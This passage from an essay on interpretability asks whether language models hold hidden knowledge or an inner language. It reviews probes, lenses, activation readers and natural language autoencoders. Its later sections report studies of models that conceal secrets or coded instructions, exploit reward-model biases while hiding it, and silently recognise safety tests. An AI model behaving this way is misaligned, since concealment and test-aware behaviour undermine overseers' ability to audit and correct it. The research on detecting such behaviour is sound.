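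They tested three open models on four kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. The internal score gave the higher average $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and kind of fact. The advantage averaged 57% for Gemma, Google's model, and 14% for Llama. In some cases the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

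Ordinary speech supports calling some of this knowledge. People who can't think of an actor's name but recognize it at once in a list will say that they knew it all along. But they pick out the name themselves, whereas in this experiment a probe trained on labelled examples picks out the right answer. The definition of $K$ requires only that a score rank the answers correctly, even if only a researcher can compute that score and the model never acts on it. The same definition would attribute knowledge of departure times to a train timetable, given a good enough reader.

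The external scores are better evidence of an ability. Asking the model whether an answer was true gave a higher $K$ than the other external scores in every combination, which explains why Llama's gap was so small. Models can therefore sometimes confirm answers they are unlikely to generate. By Ryle's standard this is limited knowledge, because no outside classifier is involved.

Later research suggests that such probes may detect recall rather than truth. In *Large Language Models Do Not Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), Chi Seng Cheang and colleagues compared two kinds of false answer. Some came from real associations with the subject of the question, as when a model wrongly answers with a city to which the person in question has strong links. Others had little to do with the subject. Only the second kind had activations clearly different from those of correct answers. Cheang and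 colleagues concluded that activations reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether what it recalls is true. A probe that detects recall could therefore rank many answers correctly, but it would go wrong where the model had a strong false association.

Hidden knowledge is easier to establish when it affects what a model does. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but wouldn't state the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers could often extract these secrets by writing the first few words of the model's reply and letting it continue. The evidence of knowledge here comes from the model's behaviour rather than from a probe, since its advice would have been different if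 it had learned that the user was a man. In the same way, the silent Muscovite's opinion of Stalin might have shown in which neighbours he avoided.

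## Whether a network has an inner language that can be translated

An entry in Chalmers's thought log would be a sentence, but the state it describes is a list of numbers. Researchers often call producing the sentence from the numbers translation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announces a method for describing activations in English, says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". But translation normally runs from one language to another, and something can be described in English without being in a language itself, as a landscape can.

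### What would make it a language

A language has symbols that recur with much the same meaning, as the word "dog" does from one page to the next. It also has rules for combining them, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same words but different meanings. Because a sentence's meaning depends on its words and their arrangement, people can understand sentences they have never met before. Some philosophers add that a language needs a community of users. Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that a person who recorded a private sensation with a sign whose use nobody else could check would be unable to tell using it correctly from only seeming to.

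The weights don't have recurring symbols. A weight's effect depends on its position in a matrix, so the value 0.08 may occur thousands of times in a file without having a common meaning. Activations are better candidates for symbols, since the same direction can appear for many inputs and have a similar effect each time.

Processing a language is also different from thinking in one. A pocket calculator accepts and displays decimal numerals but typically works with binary digits inside. A model that reads and writes French might similarly compute in some other medium. Models use a human language as a working medium when they write out their reasoning before answering, because each written word becomes part of the next input. But even then, some of the computation happens outside the written text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites experiments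 in which researchers cut this reasoning short or put errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same.

### Fodor's argument for an inner code

Fodor, Dennett's opponent in the dispute about the chess program, made the best-known case for an inner language in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He compared the mind to a computer that translates its programming language into machine code. The computer doesn't have to understand machine code, because it is built to carry out the instructions. Fodor could therefore propose that the mind contains sentences without also proposing an inner reader to understand them.

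In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned this into an argument against neural networks. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. An inner language explains why, since both thoughts have the same parts. A network could apparently have one thought without the other, so it would be a coincidence if it had both. They added that a network built to guarantee both would merely implement an inner language.

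Paul Smolensky replied that vectors can have parts without being strings of symbols. Simply adding a vector for John to one for Mary won't do, because the sum is the same in either order. Smolensky first multiplied each person's vector by a vector for their role. Let John be $j = (1, 0)$ and Mary $m = (0, 1)$, and let the roles of lover and loved be $a = (1, 0)$ and $p = (0, 1)$, all written as columns. Then

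$$ja^{\top} + mp^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad ma^{\top} + jp^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix represents John loving Mary and the second Mary loving John. Multiplying either matrix by $a$ gives the vector for the person who loves. With less simple vectors, every number in the matrix would mix several parts, but the multiplication would still work as long as the role vectors were orthogonal and had length one.

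Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that such parts aren't present in the sum the way words are present in a sentence, and so can't cause anything. The two-weight memory suggests they can, since each of its components could affect one answer without changing another, even though none had weights of its own.

Language models seem to do something of this kind. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave models short texts about where two people lived. They found that the vectors for a person and that person's country shared a kind of tag, and swapping the tags made the models mix up who lived where. In 2025 Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that tags based on position become unreliable in the middle of longer lists, and models supplement them with other cues. These are rules for combining a few facts in a prompt, which is much less than a grammar.

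Fodor also thought that the inner language must be innate. He argued that to learn the word "rabbit", a child has to guess what it applies to and test the guess, which requires an inner term with the same meaning. Neural networks are hard to reconcile with this argument because their weights start out random, so they begin with no inner language in which to state a guess. Training still gets them to use "rabbit" competently. Fodor could deny that such a network has the concept, but he would need a reason other than how it learned.

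### Do models think in English?

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Chris Wendler and colleagues looked for an internal working language in the Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90% English. They used the logit lens, which takes the vector from a middle layer and scores the vocabulary with the network's final matrix, skipping the remaining layers. When a prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur", the last layers favoured the Chinese character for flower, but several layers earlier the English word "flower" scored higher.

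Wendler and colleagues preferred the explanation that the model's middle layers work with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They considered this more careful than concluding that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese. The logit lens can't distinguish between these explanations because its output is always a token. If a state meant *flower* in no particular language, the lens would still return the nearest word, which would probably be English in a model trained mostly on English.

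Experiments that change the activations are more informative. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2025), Clément Dumas, Wendler and colleagues moved activations between translation prompts and could change the concept without changing the output language, and vice versa. They also averaged a concept's activations over several languages and put the average into the model, which then translated slightly better. If the activations had encoded an English word, mixing them with those of its foreign equivalents should have made the word less clear.

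English may still have a special role. Lisa Schut, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar reported in 2025 that vectors computed from English text steered a model's output better than vectors computed from text in the language the model was using. The logit lens can't have caused that difference.

Lindsey and colleagues found the clearest signs of structure in their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, along with others specific to the prompt's language. When they replaced the features for opposites with ones for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or one output language with another, in the same way.

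These features recur, and the model combines an operation, a word and a language, each of which researchers can change separately. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks would lack, although it covers only one simple type of question. Researchers gave the features their English names, but the features are active in French and Chinese regardless of those names. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the shared features had stronger direct connections to English outputs than to outputs in other languages.

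*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that is not yet peer-reviewed, reports that the proportion of shared circuitry grows with model size. It describes the English-like workspace as a hypothesis about particular models. It also cites a study in which altering language-specific neurons did not reliably improve performance in languages with little training text. Such neurons may control which language the model produces without storing much of its ability in that language.

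### Unspoken words

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which improves on the logit lens. Its readout, the Jacobian lens, doesn't pretend that the later layers do nothing. It estimates their average effect. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position, then

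$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The average runs over positions in 1,000 prompts, $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the vector, and $W_U$ is the matrix that scores tokens. The result ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging matters because an activation might lead to a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt.

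When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it answered with only the numbers. Meanwhile, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In some safety tests, the lens returned "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could cause bad behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. When the researchers suppressed all such word-like representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

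The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" then appeared in the lens, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This suggests that what the model is ready to say influences what it does silently.

This is good evidence for recurring symbols, since one direction has a similar effect across many contexts and many parts of the network use it. The evidence for sentences is much weaker. The paper defines the "J-space" as the set of all sums of a few of these word vectors, each multiplied by a positive number. Addition ignores order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give the same sum. The network may record the arrangement in other features or across positions, but the lens returns only a list of words. In Chalmers's example of a system with *kill*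 and *humans* both active, that list would be the same whether the system represented a plan to kill humans or a prohibition on killing them.

The lens takes its words from the tokeniser's vocabulary. It has one vector for each token and ranks the tokens, so one always comes first, even when none fits. The basic method doesn't cover concepts that take several tokens to write, although the researchers describe extensions for them. There are also more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors may be able to add up to any activation. Only the restriction to a few words at a time gives the J-space any content, and the researchers acknowledge that the exact number is somewhat arbitrary. They claim that models have a shared workspace, like the one some neuroscientists attribute to the brain, but such a workspace can hold words that don't form a language.

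### Translating by effect

The Jacobian lens characterises a state by its effect on what comes later. Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein had used a similar idea in *Translating Neuralese* (2017) to translate the messages that programs sent each other. In one of their games, two programs each steered a car without seeing the other and had to avoid colliding. They learned to cooperate by exchanging vectors whose meanings nobody had chosen.

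Andreas and colleagues had no dictionary of vectors and English phrases. They proposed that a vector $z$ and a phrase $w$ mean the same if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. The best translation of $z$ is then

$$\mathrm{tr}(z) = \arg\min_w \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\beta(z)\,\|\,\beta(w))\right]$$

where $\beta$ gives the listener's beliefs after receiving the message, and the average covers what the listener might already see. Suppose a vector makes it 90% likely that the other car is moving and 10% likely that it is waiting. If "going now" makes these 80% and 20%, the mismatch is 0.05 bits. If "after you" makes them 30% and 70%, it is 1.15 bits, so "going now" is the better translation. The probabilities come from recording which messages programs and people send in which situations. Choosing the phrase that occurs most often in the same situations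 would be simpler, but it would favour phrases that people use all the time.

This method requires the programs' messages and the people's phrases to be about the same set of situations, much as vec2vec needs similar kinds of text. The researchers must also already understand the people's phrases. The programs' messages are closer to a language than most activations are, because two programs rely on them and a bad message can cause a crash, whereas activations in a single network are used only by its own later layers.

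W. V. Quine doubted that such evidence could single out one correct translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean *rabbit*, *undetached rabbit part* or *brief stage of a rabbit*, since wherever one is present, so are the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the question depends on how the linguist translates "same". Quine thought each translation would fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, given suitable adjustments elsewhere. He concluded that there is no fact about which one is right.

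Andreas and colleagues' criterion makes this less troubling but doesn't refute it. "There's a rabbit" and "there are some undetached rabbit parts" give a listener the same beliefs about what is in the grass, so by that criterion they are equally good translations. Either works equally well for people who want to cooperate or to predict a network's next move.

Quine thought that even all the physical facts would leave the choice between translations open, so inspecting a network's internals would not have changed his mind. But most disputes about what a network's state means are more ordinary. If one researcher thinks a state means *Texas* and another thinks it means *a place with cowboys*, they can compare how it affects answers to questions about Texas and Wyoming.

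### Readouts that answer in sentences

A list of words or a chosen phrase is still far from a thought log. Since 2024 researchers have tried using one language model (the reader) to describe the activations of another (the target) in full sentences. The simplest method, Patchscopes, requires no training if the reader is a copy of the target. A researcher takes a vector from the target and puts it into the reader in place of a word, for instance at the end of a list of names, each with a short description. The reader then continues with a description of whatever the vector seems to stand for.

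LatentQA trains the reader to answer questions about the target's activations. Its training examples come from conversations in which the target follows an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The reader receives the target's activations and a question, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Training adjusts the reader's weights until it gives the right answer, which the researchers know from the instruction.

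Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the reader predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it receives. The reader's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation $v$. At an early layer, the program adds $v$ to the reader's own vector $h$ at that placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

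$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Karvonen and colleagues tested these readers on models that concealed information, using only activations from prompts that didn't reveal the answer. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without outputting it. The reader identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, models followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the reader scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The readers' training included no activations from models that concealed information. However, the researchers warn that the readers often give wrong answers with no indication of uncertainty.

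### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

A reader of this kind is itself a language model with a great deal of general knowledge. If it says that the currency of the United States is the dollar, it may have found "dollar" in the target's activations. It may also have found only "United States" there and supplied the rest. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on six kinds of fact from earlier evaluations. They compared the readers with the same model given the original text and the question, and no activations:

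| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LatentQA reader | 64% | 61% |
| Same model, text only | 64% | 68% |

The activations gave no overall advantage. Patchscopes did worst, even though the vector was tried at every layer of the reader and a single output containing the answer counted as success.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the target's input from its activations, and had another model answer the questions from the reconstruction. On most of the six kinds of fact, this method did about as well as the LatentQA reader. A reader could therefore succeed by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. This doesn't prove that LatentQA readers work this way, but their scores on these questions can't rule it out.

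For a harder test, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts about fictional people. When a person's name suggested their origins, the LatentQA reader gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that names no longer indicated the country, its accuracy fell to 3%. When both the names and the answers were invented, it got none right, although the target model had learned the facts.

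They also reversed the roles by training the reader, instead of the target, on the invented facts. The LatentQA reader gave the invented answers to between 12% and 45% of questions, depending on the topic, while supposedly describing a target that had not been trained on them. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these matches may have been due to chance, but even the list of possible answers must have come from the reader.

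Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the test, using shuffled facts about 100 invented people. Their reader had trained only on the original model and had never learned the facts, and the prompt contained only a name. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to 14% with the full training, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku it reached 35%. These scores are low, but Li and colleagues' own probes had reached only 25% on a related set, and the target models had learned the facts weakly, answering over 80% of open questions correctly but doing little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

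Readers can therefore get some information from activations that is in neither the prompt nor their own training. The secret-word results also support this. A trained reader might gain a few points just by naming common foods and sports more often, so a cleaner comparison would give it activations for the same names from a target that had never learned the facts. Li and colleagues suggest a more general form of this test, which serves the same purpose for sentence readouts as control tasks do for probes. It uses prompts that the reader and target would answer differently. If the reader changes its answer to match the target's once it has the activations, the new answer probably came from them.

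Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make copying from the prompt less useful during training. Another language model split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that shouldn't be answerable from the text of the first part. The reader received activations from the first part only. This and other changes raised the reader's chance-corrected score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435.

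In one test, the reader had to explain why a model was about to go back on its reasoning. An earlier reader scored 1.26 out of 5 using the last token's activations and 2.10 using those of the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than the same model got when given the full text, and that comparison is more convincing than a high score alone.

The answers still need checking. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes publicly released readers whose answers were often too vague to be wrong, and which confidently made things up when asked for details. Some poor scores came from a bias towards answering "No". One reader got only 50% of yes-or-no questions right, but it favored "Yes" more strongly in a true case than in a false one 83% of the time. Bauer and colleagues also suggest asking the same question repeatedly. On the secret words, single answers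 were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised this to 94.3%, but left fewer than a fifth of the cases. Agreement is a weaker guide when the reader is strongly biased towards one answer, because it can repeat the same mistake ten times.

### Descriptions that survive a round trip

Training a reader on questions requires researchers who know the right answers, and nobody knows them for a model's unspoken reasoning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by having a second model turn the description back into an activation:

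1. A copy of the target receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
2. A shortened copy of the target reads $z$, without seeing $h$, and produces a vector $\hat h$.
3. Training rewards the writer for descriptions that make $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$ small, and trains the second model to reconstruct $h$ more accurately.

This goal does not require $z$ to be readable. In early attempts the descriptions sometimes turned into gibberish, but the second model could still recover the activation from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore kept the descriptions in English by starting both models on summaries of the preceding text written by Claude, and by penalising the writer for drifting too far from that style. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

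The two models might still have been using a code hidden in the wording. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. So the second model mostly relies on what the descriptions mean. The result also counts against treating the English text as a transcript, because the French translations work nearly as well.

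Editing a description can change the target model's output. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, the model ended the couplet with the new rhyme about half the time. The original description had therefore captured something that affected the rhyme.

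But a description can identify a model's internal state without correctly explaining what that state does. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with the model that answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first gives a reader any idea how the model arrived at Texas. If the second model reconstructed the same vector from both phrases, training would not favor either one. A false explanation that led to the same vector would do equally well.

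Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own measurements partly support this. Deleting a true claim about the input usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but false claims on a related subject helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did. The proportion of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives clearer evidence. In all 320 comparisons, a description matched its own activation better than a description of another activation did. But when the true description was compared with fluent versions that had one, two or four claims changed to be false, it matched better only 56 to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

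Better training may limit false claims in descriptions of activations. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) rewarded each description for fitting the whole range of activations compatible with it, not just one, and false claims grew more slowly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduced false claims, partly by using activations from several layers and positions, but found that long training can make the descriptions less useful for some audits.

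Li and colleagues' question about whose knowledge appears in the answer also applies to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' most impressive test. They studied a model that had learned from invented documents about the biases of the systems that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model exploited these biases and concealed that it was doing so. The writer's descriptions of the model's activations sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study behind the documents, although the study was not in the prompt or in the data used to train the writer. But the writer had started as a copy of the model, so it had the documents in its own weights and could have supplied the name itself. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it matters a great deal to the claim that the activations contained a thought about the Oxford study.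 Giving the same writer activations from an ordinary model on the same prompts would help to show where the name came from.

The descriptions also indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised safety tests without saying so. They mentioned being tested more often in tests than in ordinary use. Making the test prompts more realistic reduced these mentions or left them unchanged in all 11 tests. Šekrst and Geld object that a state registering artificial wording would behave the same way, without any belief about being tested. The false alarms are also suggestive, because the method flagged only two of 50 coding conversations and both were about designing evaluations. Unlike Quine's rabbits and rabbit parts, these interpretations make different predictions. A prompt that is obviously artificial but clearly not a test should activate a state that registers artificial wording but leave a belief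 about being tested unchanged.
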